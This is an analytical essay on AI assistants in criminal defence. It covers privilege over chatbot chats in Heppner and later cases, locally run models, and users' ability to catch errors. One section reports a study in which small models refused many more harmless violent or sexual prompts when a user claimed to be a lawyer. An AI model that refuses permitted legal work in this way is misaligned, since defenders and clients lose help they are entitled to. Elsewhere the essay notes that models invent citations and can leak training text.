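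American prosecutors already use chat histories. Racovsky (2026), in *ChatGPT como testigo*, reports that the Washington Post found at least 12 cases involving such histories in two years, some of them civil. A CNN story carried by KRDO describes a man charged with two murders. According to the charging documents, he asked ChatGPT a question, was told it sounded dangerous, and then asked, "How would they find out". He was not seeking legal advice. Until 2026, no American court seems to have decided whether a defendant who sought legal advice from a chatbot could keep the conversation from prosecutors.

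### Privilege and work product

Attorney-client privilege protects what a client and a lawyer tell each other. A communication has to meet three conditions:

1. It is between a client and a lawyer, or someone who helps the lawyer, such as an interpreter.
2. They intend to keep it confidential, and do.
3. Its purpose is to get or give legal advice.

When a client talks confidentially with a lawyer to get legal advice, attorney-client privilege lets the client refuse to reveal the conversation and stop the lawyer from revealing it. Without this rule, people would hide damaging facts from their own lawyers. The privilege covers the conversation but not the facts, so a neighbour who saw the client take a bicycle can still testify. A client who repeats the conversation to an outsider usually loses the protection, which lawyers call waiver.

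The work-product doctrine protects preparation for a case, such as notes on a witness or a list of the weak points in the defence. A judge can order a party to hand over some of this material if the opponent needs it badly enough. But the protection is harder to lose than privilege, because showing the material to an outsider usually waives the protection only if an opponent is likely to get the material as a result. Courts disagree about whether the doctrine covers what a client prepares without the lawyer, and much of the dispute about chatbots depends on that question.

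### United States v. Heppner

Bradley Heppner, a Texas financial executive, learned in 2025 that federal prosecutors were investigating him for fraud. Without his lawyers' knowledge, he used Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to write reports on the arguments he might make, and he later sent them the reports. When the FBI arrested him in November, agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents that recorded his exchanges with Claude. His lawyers claimed that the documents were confidential, and the prosecutors agreed not to read them until the judge ruled on the claim.

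The judge, Jed Rakoff, in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (2026), ruled for the prosecutors. He gave three reasons why attorney-client privilege did not apply:

1. Claude is not a lawyer. Rakoff considered this enough to decide the question.
2. The exchanges were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect what users typed and what Claude answered, to train Claude on that data, and to disclose it to others, including government regulators.
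3. Heppner did not use Claude to obtain legal advice, since his lawyers had not asked him to use it and Claude disclaims giving such advice. Rakoff thought this point was closer, because the lawyers said Heppner had been preparing to talk to them.

Heppner's documents did not become privileged when he later sent them to his lawyers. He had also typed in things his lawyers had told him, and Rakoff wrote in a footnote that this waived any privilege in that information. The footnote could affect many ordinary clients. Someone who pastes a letter from his public defender into a chatbot because he doesn't understand it may be giving up the privilege in the letter.

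The work-product claim failed because, in criminal cases in Rakoff's circuit, the doctrine covers material prepared "by or at the behest of counsel", and Heppner had acted on his own. His documents later influenced his lawyers' strategy but did not reveal it. Heppner also relied on a federal rule that exempts a defendant's own case documents from pretrial disclosure. Rakoff held that the rule did not apply because the FBI had seized the documents with a warrant instead of requesting them.

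A jury later convicted Heppner, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, but that doesn't show that the documents contributed. Law360's *AI Docs Sent By Exec To Attys Not Privileged, Judge Says* (2026) reported that Rakoff had suggested at the February hearing that using them at trial could be problematic. But even if the jury never sees a defence plan, prosecutors who have read it can prepare an answer to every argument in it.

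The opinion is least convincing in its reading of the privacy policy. The law firm Paul Weiss points out that, under the version Rakoff cited, Anthropic would train on conversations only if it had flagged them for safety review or the user had reported them or opted in. Many companies, including law firms, also reserve the right to give data to the authorities. *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* (Langan, Herrera and Nugent, 2026) reports that Anthropic's January 2026 policy allows training unless the user opts out. A judge would now have better grounds for that part of the reasoning.

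### If a lawyer directs the use, or the service is confidential

National Law Review argues that the result depended on two facts, the consumer privacy terms and the lack of direction from a lawyer, and that changing either would change the analysis. This seems right about the lawyer's direction but not about the privacy terms. Even if Anthropic had promised Heppner complete confidentiality, he would probably have lost, because Claude would still not have been a lawyer and he would still have acted alone.

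Direction from a lawyer could matter more. Rakoff wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, Claude "might arguably" have functioned like a professional who acts as the lawyer's agent. This refers to the *Kovel* doctrine. According to NAAG (2026), the association of American state attorneys general, the doctrine protects communications with outside experts who help a lawyer give advice. In the original case the expert was an accountant. Rakoff did not have to decide whether the doctrine can cover a chatbot, and a lawyer who relied on it would still need to show that the exchange was confidential.

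Lawyers who type the questions themselves are in a stronger position. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) cites a 2025 federal ruling from California that protected both the prompts lawyers had typed into the tool for an investigation and the tool's answers. But a confidentiality clause can't stop a court order. Bloomberg Government's *Client's AI Chats Aren't Privileged. What's the Rule for Counsel?* (2026) notes that Microsoft, for example, reserves the right to share stored data in response to legal process. The lawyer might then have to argue about privilege after the company has already received a warrant.

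### Later rulings

Most other courts have protected AI-assisted preparation, but in civil cases. Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026) and Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* describe these rulings from 2026:

| Case | Court and month | Who used the tool | Work-product result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Warner v. Gilbarco* | Federal, Michigan, February | Self-represented plaintiff | Protected |
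| *Heppner* | Federal, New York, February | Criminal defendant with lawyers | Not protected |
| *Morgan v. V2X* | Federal, Colorado, March | Self-represented plaintiff | Protected, except the name of the tool |
| *Tym v. Cerno* | Federal, New Mexico, April | Self-represented plaintiff | Protected |
| *Tate Group v. Legacy* | Texas, June | Business with lawyers | Most chats protected |
| *Assini v. Hayward* | New York state, June | Self-represented civil defendant | Protected, and a subpoena to OpenAI quashed |
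| *Fontainebleau v. Boteach* | Federal, Florida, October | Civil defendant | No blanket protection, only document by document |

The judge in *Warner* reasoned that AI programs are "tools, not persons", so typing into one does not disclose anything to an opponent. Baker Donelson attributes the split between *Warner* and *Heppner* to whether the person who used the tool was acting as their own lawyer. That fits most of the cases but not *Tate*, where the court protected a party that had lawyers, as *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) points out. The wording of the rules explains the results better. The Texas rule covers material prepared "by or for a party", and the federal rule for civil cases is similar. The criminal standard that Rakoff applied in *Heppner* covers only what lawyers and their agents prepare.

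These cases don't directly cover a criminal defendant without a lawyer. The reasoning in *Morgan* should protect his preparation, because he is his own advocate. But the judge in *Morgan* also relied on the material being unlikely to reach an opponent without legal process to compel it, and prosecutors can use search warrants to get it. The bicycle suspect, who hasn't yet been charged, would also have to show that he was preparing a defence and not just asking a worried question.

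Charlotin, who also keeps a database of rulings on AI and privilege, lists one other criminal case, *United States v. Zhuo*. His entry records only that a New York federal court suggested in April 2026 that the legal advice involved was not privileged. None of the rulings that Baker Donelson surveyed by mid-2026 came from an appeal court, so no other court has to follow them.

### The main criticism of Heppner

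Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who runs a company that builds AI for courts, published the main academic criticism in the *Sedona Conference Journal* in April 2026. Klapper once worked at the firm that defended Heppner. As Langan and colleagues summarise it, their argument has these steps:

1. A chatbot is a computational tool, so asking whether talking to it meets the conditions for privilege is a mistake. A court should ask whether the information was privileged to begin with, and then whether using the tool waived the privilege.
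2. Telling an outsider waives privilege because the outsider might testify, hand over the information under compulsion or choose to reveal it. Claude cannot do these things.
3. Courts have long accepted that lawyers can store confidential files with cloud companies whose staff could technically read them.
4. Typing privileged information into Claude therefore does not waive the privilege.

Langan and colleagues reply that a model trained on users' conversations can reproduce parts of them, so an unusual combination of names and events might appear in an answer to a stranger. Researchers have extracted training text from several commercial models, including long passages of books from Claude. Langan and colleagues concede that this risk may be tiny, and a prosecutor is much more likely to obtain the chat from a phone. Their better reply is that Rakoff, as a trial judge, had to follow the narrower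 work-product standard that an appeal court had set for criminal cases 23 years earlier. Critics say he should have accepted what a party prepares alone as work product, and McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) still calls that part of the ruling surprising.

The critics seem to have the better argument on confidentiality. It is hard to see why a draft should keep its protection in a cloud word processor but lose it in a chatbot, at least if the company doesn't train on it. But their approach would mainly help people like Heppner, who had privileged information from lawyers to protect. The bicycle suspect has never spoken to a lawyer, so he has no privileged information and would fail at the first step.

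### Outside the United States

A British tribunal has gone further than Rakoff on confidentiality. In *Munir*, an immigration case from November 2025 in Charlotin's database, the Upper Tribunal observed that putting client letters into an open tool such as ChatGPT places them "on the internet in the public domain" and waives privilege. It considered closed tools such as Microsoft Copilot safe for summarising. The description of ChatGPT is technically doubtful, because other users can't look up what someone typed. Still, a lawyer in England who ignored the tribunal's view would risk trouble with the regulator as well as harm to the case.

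Rakoff's requirement that a lawyer direct the work may not carry over so easily to Malawi or Ghana, where judges would more probably look to English decisions than to his. English law has a separate litigation privilege, which can cover a client's own confidential communications with outsiders if their dominant purpose is to prepare for a case. A Malawian or Ghanaian judge could therefore reject Rakoff's view of work product while agreeing that a consumer chatbot is not confidential.

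Where the evidence is stored may matter more than the doctrine. A Malawian prosecutor who wanted records from an American company would normally have to go through a slow process between governments, while looking at the suspect's phone would be much easier.

### Running the model in the office

The usual way to protect confidentiality is to download a language model and run it on the office's own computer. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights (the numbers that training produced), and free software such as Ollama can run the models without an internet connection. The client's story then stays in the office, and no outside company holds a copy that a prosecutor could demand.

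The computer's memory limits the size of the model an office can run. A model with 8 billion weights needs 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A compressed version with four bits per weight needs about 4 gigabytes but loses some accuracy. Either version fits on one high-end gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes. The largest open models need far more expensive machines.

Small models can be much worse at legal questions, as Llama 3 8B was compared with GPT-5 on the civil code questions. The gap isn't always so large. On Canadian law, the small Gemma 4 E4B matched the reference answers slightly more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older commercial model.

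The search has to run in the office too. If the assistant sends each question to an outside company to compute its embedding, the client's facts leave the office before they reach the private model. Somebody also has to secure the machine, make backups, repair it, update the library and repeat the tests whenever the model changes. An outside provider spreads that work over thousands of customers. Malawi's Legal Aid Bureau would have to pay a technician or use a lawyer's time.

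### Refusals in violent and sexual cases

A model run inside the office may also refuse to help. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models that a lawyer might run for privacy: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 4 E4B, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and Apertus 8B, a Swiss model. The researchers took 200 prompts in each of five categories (violence, sexual content, and harmful, unethical and illegal acts) from OR-Bench, a collection of requests that look dangerous but are harmless. They gave each model every prompt on its own, and again after a sentence in which the user claimed to be either a defence lawyer with a client or legal counsel working for a national supreme court. They adapted the court wording from prompts used at a real supreme court.

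These claims of a professional reason raised refusals by a factor of 2 to 20 in every model except Qwen, and the increases are unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). Apertus refused 4 of the 200 sexual prompts on their own and 34 when the user claimed to be a defence lawyer. Llama went from 1 to 15 in the same category when the user claimed to work for the court. Qwen refused 21 of all 1,000 prompts on their own, and the claims barely changed that number.

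The researchers then tried the court sentence in French and German. Adding up the five categories gives these refusals out of 1,000 prompts:

| Model | French, no claim | French, court counsel | German, no claim | German, court counsel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 165 | 461 | 160 | 521 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 62 | 125 | 40 | 74 |
| Apertus 8B | 14 | 250 | 19 | 31 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

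Kucherenko and colleagues conclude that the effect is much weaker in German than in French. That is true of Apertus, whose refusals rose almost 18-fold in French and by about two-thirds in German. The researchers checked by hand that Apertus had complied with the German requests. But Llama's refusals rose more in German than in French, so the totals don't support a general rule about the two languages. A Swiss office that works in both would have to test its own model in each, and these results can't be used to predict what would happen in Chichewa.

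The researchers also tested the models on 30 real legal documents from the Swiss Federal Supreme Court and the files that the US Justice Department released on Jeffrey Epstein. Adding the court sentence raised Llama's refusals from 3 to 16 in English, but only from 2 to 3 in French and from 3 to 4 in German. Apertus's refusals rose from 0 to 5 in French, while Gemma and Qwen rarely refused. The researchers treat these results as a rough check because 30 documents are too few for statistical analysis.

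The experiment has other limits. A program counted refusals by looking for typical phrases, so it missed indirect ones, such as an answer that changes the subject. The OR-Bench prompts are not legal tasks, and the study used only one wording for each role. It had no neutral comparison, such as a user who claims to be a baker, so the effect may come from any personal introduction rather than the mention of legal work. The researchers put the role in the user's message, whereas an office would often put it in the model's standing instructions. Qwen's willingness to answer is also not evidence that its answers are right.

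The models probably refuse because developers train them to decline requests about violence, sexual abuse and crime, and they partly learn to react to the words. A lawyer can describe most of a bicycle theft without using any of those words, but can't summarise a rape complaint or translate a post-mortem report without them. Prompts about illegal acts drew the most refusals overall, so requests about theft cases can be refused too, but the sexual category had the largest relative increase. Rape and murder cases often have long files and long possible sentences, so the lawyer would lose the most help where the client most needs it. If the prosecution used a stronger service that didn't refuse, its lawyers could get through the same file faster.

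Such a refusal differs from a useful abstention because the model could have produced the translation the lawyer asked for. An office can easily reduce the problem by leaving out the sentence about its role, or by testing models on old files from violent and sexual cases and choosing one that rarely refuses.

### A contract or a private machine

Confidentiality is one of the reasons American public defenders gave for avoiding AI, and a contract with an outside service can meet part of that concern. In *Morgan*, the court allowed the parties to put each other's confidential material into an AI tool only if the contract barred the provider from training on the material or disclosing it, and let the user have the material deleted. According to Baker Donelson, the court acknowledged that these terms exclude most free and cheap tools. A poor office may therefore be unable to afford either a suitable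 contract or a good private machine.

If an office can afford both, it can divide the work between them. The date, place, court, charge and age of the accused determine which law applies, and the prosecution usually knows them already. A lawyer can give these to the stronger outside service and ask what the prosecution must prove, leaving out names and the client's account. The private model can translate or summarise the interview notes, where a lawyer who was at the interview has some chance of noticing a mistake. This division won't always work, because some legal questions depend on the client's account. For example, whether taking the bicycle was theft depends on what the client meant to do with it. The lawyer can ask about each possible intention without revealing which one the client described.

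If the office can afford only one, the contract is probably the better choice for legal research, since a wrong appeal deadline is more likely than a warrant served on the provider. The private model makes more sense when it would be dangerous for the client's account to get out, for example if he has named an accomplice or admitted to a crime the police don't know about.

A defendant at home has neither option. Even if the model ran entirely on his phone, the police could find the conversation there. An assistant for the public could reduce the danger by asking only for what is on the charge sheet and by warning people, before they start typing, not to describe what they did.

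## Whether the person using the answer can catch the mistake

A wrong answer does no harm if the user notices the error before acting on it. Courts, bar associations and developers rely on users to do this, and much of their guidance amounts to telling people to check the answers. The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that users notice in time. It depends on what users know, what they can look up and how much time they have, so the same assistant can be fairly safe in one office and dangerous in another.

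### Four things to check

Verification means comparing an answer with something other than the assistant before relying on it. A Legal Aid Bureau lawyer might ask on what grounds a magistrate can refuse bail to the bicycle suspect. If the assistant replies that the only ground is a risk that he will run away, and cites a High Court ruling, the lawyer has four things to check:

1. Existence: did the High Court ever give this ruling? A search for its name and number should settle that.
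2. Support: does the ruling say what the assistant claims? The lawyer has to read the relevant part.
3. Currency: is it still good law? A higher court may have overruled it, or parliament may have changed the statute. Commercial databases have a citator for this, a service that lists later decisions about a case and flags those that reject it.
4. Completeness: is anything decisive missing? Malawi's bail guidelines also let the magistrate consider whether the suspect would interfere with witnesses, but nothing in the answer hints at that.

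Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, argues that nobody can find an omission by reviewing the output, even in principle, because finding it requires redoing the research. This is true for anyone researching an unfamiliar question, which is when people are especially likely to turn to an assistant. As a general claim it goes a little too far, because a lawyer who has argued fifty bail applications knows the possible grounds and would notice at once if the answer left some out.

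Software can do part of the checking. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, inserted errors into excerpts from American appeal briefs, added some case summaries written by language models, and asked AI agents with search tools to find the mistakes. GPT-5 found 84% of them, including 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misdescribed cases, but only 53% of wrong page numbers. About six in ten of its warnings were false alarms, and a lawyer would have to look into each one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gave fewer false alarms (about one warning in four) but found only 63% of the errors. The test covered whether cited cases exist and support the claims made about them. It had no category for overruled cases or missing exceptions, so a clean result from such a checker is little evidence that the law cited is current or complete.

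### Who can do which check

Even checking that a cited case exists requires a nearly complete database of judgments. The test by Liu and colleagues included 132 genuine citations that a search of CourtListener, a large free collection of American judgments, did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them as errors, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. A person could easily make the same mistake. It would be more common in Malawi, where a lawyer who cannot find a ruling online often cannot tell whether the assistant invented it or nobody has digitised it. Canada is much better off because its free national database has nearly all court judgments since 2001.

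CourtListener does not show whether a case is still good law, and free collections often lack the official page numbers. Commercial databases provide both, but Liu and colleagues report charges of up to $100 per query. They also found that newer ChatGPT models cite more cases per document than early ones did, and that these cases are less famous. Lawyers have to look up obscure cases, whereas they may recognise a landmark judgment from memory.

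The table gives a rough estimate of what each user can do:

| User | Existence | Support | Currency | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defence lawyer with a commercial database | Yes, in minutes | Yes, by reading the case | Usually, with a citator | In familiar areas; otherwise by repeating the research |
| Defence lawyer with free databases | Usually in Canada, less reliably in the United States, often not in Malawi | If the full text is online | Only by searching later cases by hand | As above, but more slowly |
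| Paralegal | With a phone and a connection | For guides and simple statutes, rarely for judgments | Rarely | For routine problems covered in training |
| Defendant in custody | Rarely | Rarely | Almost never | Only for the facts of his own case |

Some American prisons provide a legal database, but a man in a police cell usually has no way to look anything up. He may have heard the assistant's answer from a relative, without the links. But he knows what happened to him, so he may spot an invented witness, as Oscar Sandoval might have if his lawyer had shown him the brief.

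### What public defenders want from AI

Cheong and colleagues, at Princeton University, first published their interviews with American public defence professionals in October 2025 and later added more. They held 14 video interviews with 17 people: 16 current or former public defenders and one investigator. The participants worked through a realistic case, in which police chased a car with a broken tail light, searched it without a warrant and found methamphetamine. The researchers had planned to ask mainly about legal research. They widened the questions when early participants explained that it was only part of the job, and eventually divided the work into five areas:

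| Area | Help that participants wanted or could imagine | What they would keep for people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence investigation | Transcribing recordings, summarising files, finding key moments in video, removing duplicates | Judging what the evidence means and checking the original |
| Legal research and writing | Surveying the law of many states, learning unfamiliar science, editing drafts | Checking every citation and doing independent research |
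| Client communication and support | Putting letters into plain English, drawing charts of the legal process | Personal conversations and social work |
| Courtroom representation | Preparing cross-examination and opening statements | Speaking to judges and juries |
| Defence strategy | Brainstorming, finding weak points in the prosecution's case | Deciding what to do, with the client |

Participants most wanted help with evidence investigation, and 16 of the 17 were eager for it. Body cameras and recorded jail calls produce more material than a defender can review, and three participants said their offices already used commercial tools to review it. Participants saw the least use for AI in the courtroom and in strategy. One pointed out that a lawyer cannot stop mid-argument to verify an AI's suggestion.

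The interviews also show why the four barriers to adoption (cost, office rules, confidentiality and quality) are hard to remove. One defender needs county approval for every purchase, and another's office permits only tools from Lexis and Westlaw. Prosecutors sometimes hand over unredacted evidence on condition that the defence keeps it out of AI systems, so the defence cannot use AI even to transcribe it. Nine participants found the output unhelpful or unreliable. Several worried most about misleading summaries, which are harder to notice than invented cases.

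The sample of 17 people is small and probably unrepresentative. The researchers wrote to more than 150 lawyers, could not pay government employees, and got practical help with interviews from only one public defender office. Six participants were law professors, one of them retired. Defenders with the heaviest caseloads were probably the least able to spare an hour for an interview. All 17 participants said human verification was essential, but the researchers did not observe them doing it.

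### Does every output need a manual check?

Cheong and colleagues argue that telling lawyers to verify all AI output gives them little guidance. Checking the citations in a motion might take two hours. But if an AI tool has searched 200 hours of video for important events, a full check would mean watching all of it, which defeats the purpose of using the tool. A lawyer can confirm in a minute that a flagged scene matches the tool's description, but has to watch the rest of the video to be sure the tool missed nothing.

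Elsewhere, the paper summarises the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 as requiring lawyers to verify all outputs. According to UNC Law Library's *ABA Formal Opinion 512*, the association issued the opinion on 29 July 2024, and it covers duties that include competence, confidentiality, honesty towards courts and the supervision of others. Under the opinion, as Vaquill quotes it, relying on a tool's output without an appropriate degree of independent verification "could violate" the duty of competence. But in a passage that Williams quotes, the right amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI [generative AI] tool and the specific task". A lawyer may check less if earlier testing gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". In the opinion's example, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise many long contracts does not necessarily have to read them all if she has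 read a smaller set herself and found the tool's summaries accurate.

The opinion therefore agrees with Cheong and colleagues more than their summary of it suggests. A defender could test a video tool on ten hours of footage that colleagues had already watched, count what it missed, and decide how far to trust it with the other 190 hours. There is no good argument for checking citations in a court filing less, because the task is small, the tools regularly get citations wrong, and courts punish lawyers who skip the check.

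An office needs test results before it can check less, and few offices have any. Williams, who works for New York's courts, found that the rules and guidelines governing AI use there repeatedly call for error rates and independent testing that do not exist, and direct lawyers, legal aid programmes and judges to assess the tools themselves. An office with 500 cases per lawyer is unlikely to run its own tests. Without them, it has to check everything to comply with the opinion, which it probably won't do.

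Formal Opinion 512 advises American lawyers on their duties. It applies to paralegals only through the lawyers who supervise them, and it does not cover defendants. New York has gone further with a model rule that judges may adopt from June 2026. Where a judge adopts it, people without lawyers must also review AI-assisted filings carefully and make sure they contain no invented authorities, although the rule doesn't give them a database for checking.

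### What people without legal training do

Research on over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong, covers few professionals. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used lay people or online crowd workers. Williams found no research on whether people without lawyers can judge the quality of AI legal writing. How often defence lawyers and defendants catch mistakes therefore has to be inferred from related evidence.

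Lay people seem willing to act on a chatbot's legal advice. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, collected 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law and had both lawyers and ChatGPT answer them. In the first experiment, 100 people in the UK rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each answer. Those who did not know who had written the answers rated ChatGPT's answers 7.23 on average and the lawyers' 6.74. In a second experiment with 78 other people, the gap was smaller but in the same direction.

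In one of the traffic questions, a man's father had received a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT accepted that name and explained what the section supposedly says. The lawyer worked out that the ticket probably referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which covers something different. ChatGPT's answer is easier to follow, and a lay reader has no reason to doubt it. The study measured stated confidence and did not grade the answers, so it can't show how often people would have acted on a wrong one.

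In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) analysed 153 Reddit posts from 2023 to early 2026 by people who had used AI for their own legal problems, including some criminal and traffic matters. About 17% reported checking the answer themselves, and in about 20% of the discussions the writer asked other users to assess it before acting. Most mentioned neither. Some people surely check without writing about it, so the real rate is probably higher. But the checks were often weak. Fifteen writers compared several chatbots, which helps little if the chatbots tend to make the same mistakes, as they did on Colombian law. Asking Reddit is also risky for a criminal defendant, because the police can read the post.

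People may learn to check answers by encountering errors. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had encountered fabricated citations several times scored 4.2 out of 5 for how much they verified, and those who had never encountered one scored 2.8. The survey can't establish which came first, since students who check more will also find more fabrications. If people do learn from experience, a defendant is at a disadvantage, because he may have only one case and learn to check too late.

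### Do citations and warnings help?

Links to sources raise the catch rate somewhat, at least on easy-to-check facts. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They saw an AI's answer each time, and half of those answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether the answer came with an explanation and with links to three sources. These are the shares of wrong answers that participants rejected:

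| AI's wrong answer | Without sources | With sources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 22% | 32% |
| Answer and explanation | 17% | 23% |

Sources helped people catch wrong answers, but explanations made people more likely to accept them. A legal assistant normally gives both. The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong without help, so the share of mistakes people caught is lower than it would be on ordinary questions.

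Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. People rejected 37% of the wrong answers when they clicked, compared with 24% when they had links but didn't click. They also spent about twice as long on the question when they clicked. Even then, they accepted almost two thirds of the wrong answers, although the linked pages were generally accurate. A forty-page judgment would be much harder to check an answer against than a page of population figures.

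A smaller study, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), suggests the same thing. It asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. For every chatbot, the students hovered over or clicked fewer than a quarter of the references, but mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5.

The evidence for warnings is weaker. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 crowd workers two logic questions from the American law school entrance test and two tasks estimating the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was right about half the time on the logic questions, and answered again. For some, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it. The reminder made people better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice on the logic questions, but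 not on the bean estimates. It did not detectably raise the share of correct final answers.

These questions required reasoning but no knowledge of law, and they were hard to look up. The reminder therefore probably worked by making people think again, which would not help a defendant who has never heard of the exception the assistant left out. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a warning that appears every time. Telling people that an answer came from a language model may do even less. In the experiment by Schneiders and colleagues, people who knew that ChatGPT had written an answer were about as willing to act on it as on a lawyer's.

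### Why the busiest offices catch the least

The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that someone checks, multiplied by the share of errors that a check finds. Suppose a defender asks an assistant 30 questions a week and three of the answers are wrong. She checks a third of the answers, chosen at random, so on average she checks one of the wrong ones. If her checks find 90% of errors, she catches an average of 0.9 errors a week and misses 2.1. Her catch rate is 30%, mainly because she leaves two thirds of the answers unchecked.

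If each check takes 15 minutes, her ten checks take two and a half hours a week. The next table shows what happens when her workload changes:

| Situation | Questions | Wrong answers | Answers checked | Errors caught | Errors missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 30 | 3 | 10 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Everything checked | 30 | 3 | 30 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Twice the questions, same time for checks | 60 | 6 | 10 | 0.9 | 5.1 |
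| Twice the questions, half the time for checks | 60 | 6 | 5 | 0.45 | 5.55 |

If the number of questions doubles, the number of errors she misses more than doubles, because she still catches the same number. Checking everything would take seven and a half hours a week. The 90% figure is also generous, because opening the links will reveal few omissions.

None of the experiments above varied people's workload, so the size of this effect in real offices is unknown, but its direction is hard to doubt. Lawyers who filed invented citations have told courts that they lacked the time to check, according to Liu and colleagues. A retired law professor in the Princeton interviews, who had once been a public defender, expected people under time pressure to take AI output at face value, and wanted a rule requiring human checks. But the shortage of lawyers that makes the assistant attractive also leaves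 them little time to check, and a rule would not change that. Checking the citations in one motion could take up the two hours or so that some Louisiana defenders have for each client.

The defender can still choose which answers to check. If she checks the ten where a mistake could most easily lead to someone losing their liberty, such as those about pleas and appeal deadlines, she misses only 0.1 errors a week among them. She still misses 2.1 in total, but the other two are in answers that matter less. To choose well, she has to recognise which questions are dangerous, and a defendant acting alone often can't do that.

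He also catches far fewer errors. If he checks one answer in six, about the rate in the Reddit posts, and finds 37% of the errors in those answers, as the people who clicked on sources did, he catches about 6% of all errors. This figure is rough because it combines two very different studies. But someone who catches so few errors gains little from being told to be careful, and is better protected by a more accurate assistant or one that sends him to a person who can check the answer.

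## Whether imperfect help is better than none

A defendant who catches only about 6% of an assistant's mistakes might still do better with it than with nobody to ask. Supporters of early use go further and argue that holding a tool back until it is nearly perfect does harm of its own. At its strongest, their argument goes like this:

1. Many people facing criminal charges get no legal advice before they make decisions that are hard to reverse.
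2. Human advice also fails. Lawyers and paralegals make mistakes, especially when they are short of time.
3. Assistants cost little per question, and they are improving.
4. People who get an assistant's advice do better, on average, than they would have done without it.
5. Delay therefore has victims too: the people whom the assistant would have helped in the meantime.

Most of the weight rests on the claim that people do better with the assistant, which also has the least evidence behind it.

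Prisoners in East Africa often lack timely legal advice. Justice Defenders (2026), a non-profit whose paralegals work inside prisons in Kenya and Uganda, says that half of the region's prisoners are still waiting for a sentence. One of them, Wamala Enock, had spent more than two years on remand before anyone explained the requirements for bail to him. American defendants usually get a lawyer, but they get little of that lawyer's time. Casey Costigan, an Illinois chief judge, says in WGLT's *More McLean County defendants are using ChatGPT as their lawyers* (2026) that a public defender might spend 20 minutes with a client, while a private lawyer could spend an hour or two.

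Human error is just as well documented. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases that a Los Angeles court had decided for the plaintiff. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% should have ended in a smaller award, and 32% needed corrections before judgment. The court's lawyers have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. These were civil cases, but public defenders are similarly short of time. Still, human mistakes don't show that an assistant makes fewer. At equal error rates, a chatbot's errors would do more lasting damage, because a client whose lawyer makes a mistake has some chance of a remedy, as Anthony Cooper had, while a self-represented defendant who follows a chatbot has almost none.

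Assistants are cheap for the user, though somebody still has to pay for the library and the testing. They are also improving, but they started from a low level on complex work. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) cites an October 2026 test of multi-step legal tasks in which the leading model fully passed only about a quarter. Rapid improvement is partly a reason to wait. If six months of work would halve a tool's error rate, people who use it now face twice the risk of a wrong answer that they would face then. But someone arrested tonight can't wait six months, so the argument supports a short delay for testing much better than an open-ended one.

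### A rule for comparing help with no help

As before, *e* is the share of answers that are wrong and *c* is the catch rate. Let *B* be the benefit of a right answer and *H* the harm of a wrong one that nobody catches. Help is better than none when

(1 − *e*) × *B* > *e* × (1 − *c*) × *H*

The rule assumes that a wrong answer does no harm if the user catches it. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, an uncaught wrong one costs 20, and 10% of answers are wrong:

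| Wrong answers caught | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Net value per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.9 | 2.0 | −1.1 |
| 6% | 0.9 | 1.88 | −0.98 |
| 55% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.9 | 0.4 | +0.5 |

The same assistant is worse than no help for a defendant who works alone and catches 6% of its errors, but clearly useful to someone who catches 80%. For the defendant to do as well with it as without it, its error rate would have to fall to about 5%.

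Abstention can achieve more than that. Suppose the assistant declines 20 questions in every 100, including 8 of the 10 it would have got wrong. It then gives 78 right answers and 2 wrong ones, and the net value for the defendant rises from −0.98 to about +0.40, even if the refusals are worth nothing to him. It is difficult, however, to build an assistant that can identify which questions to decline.

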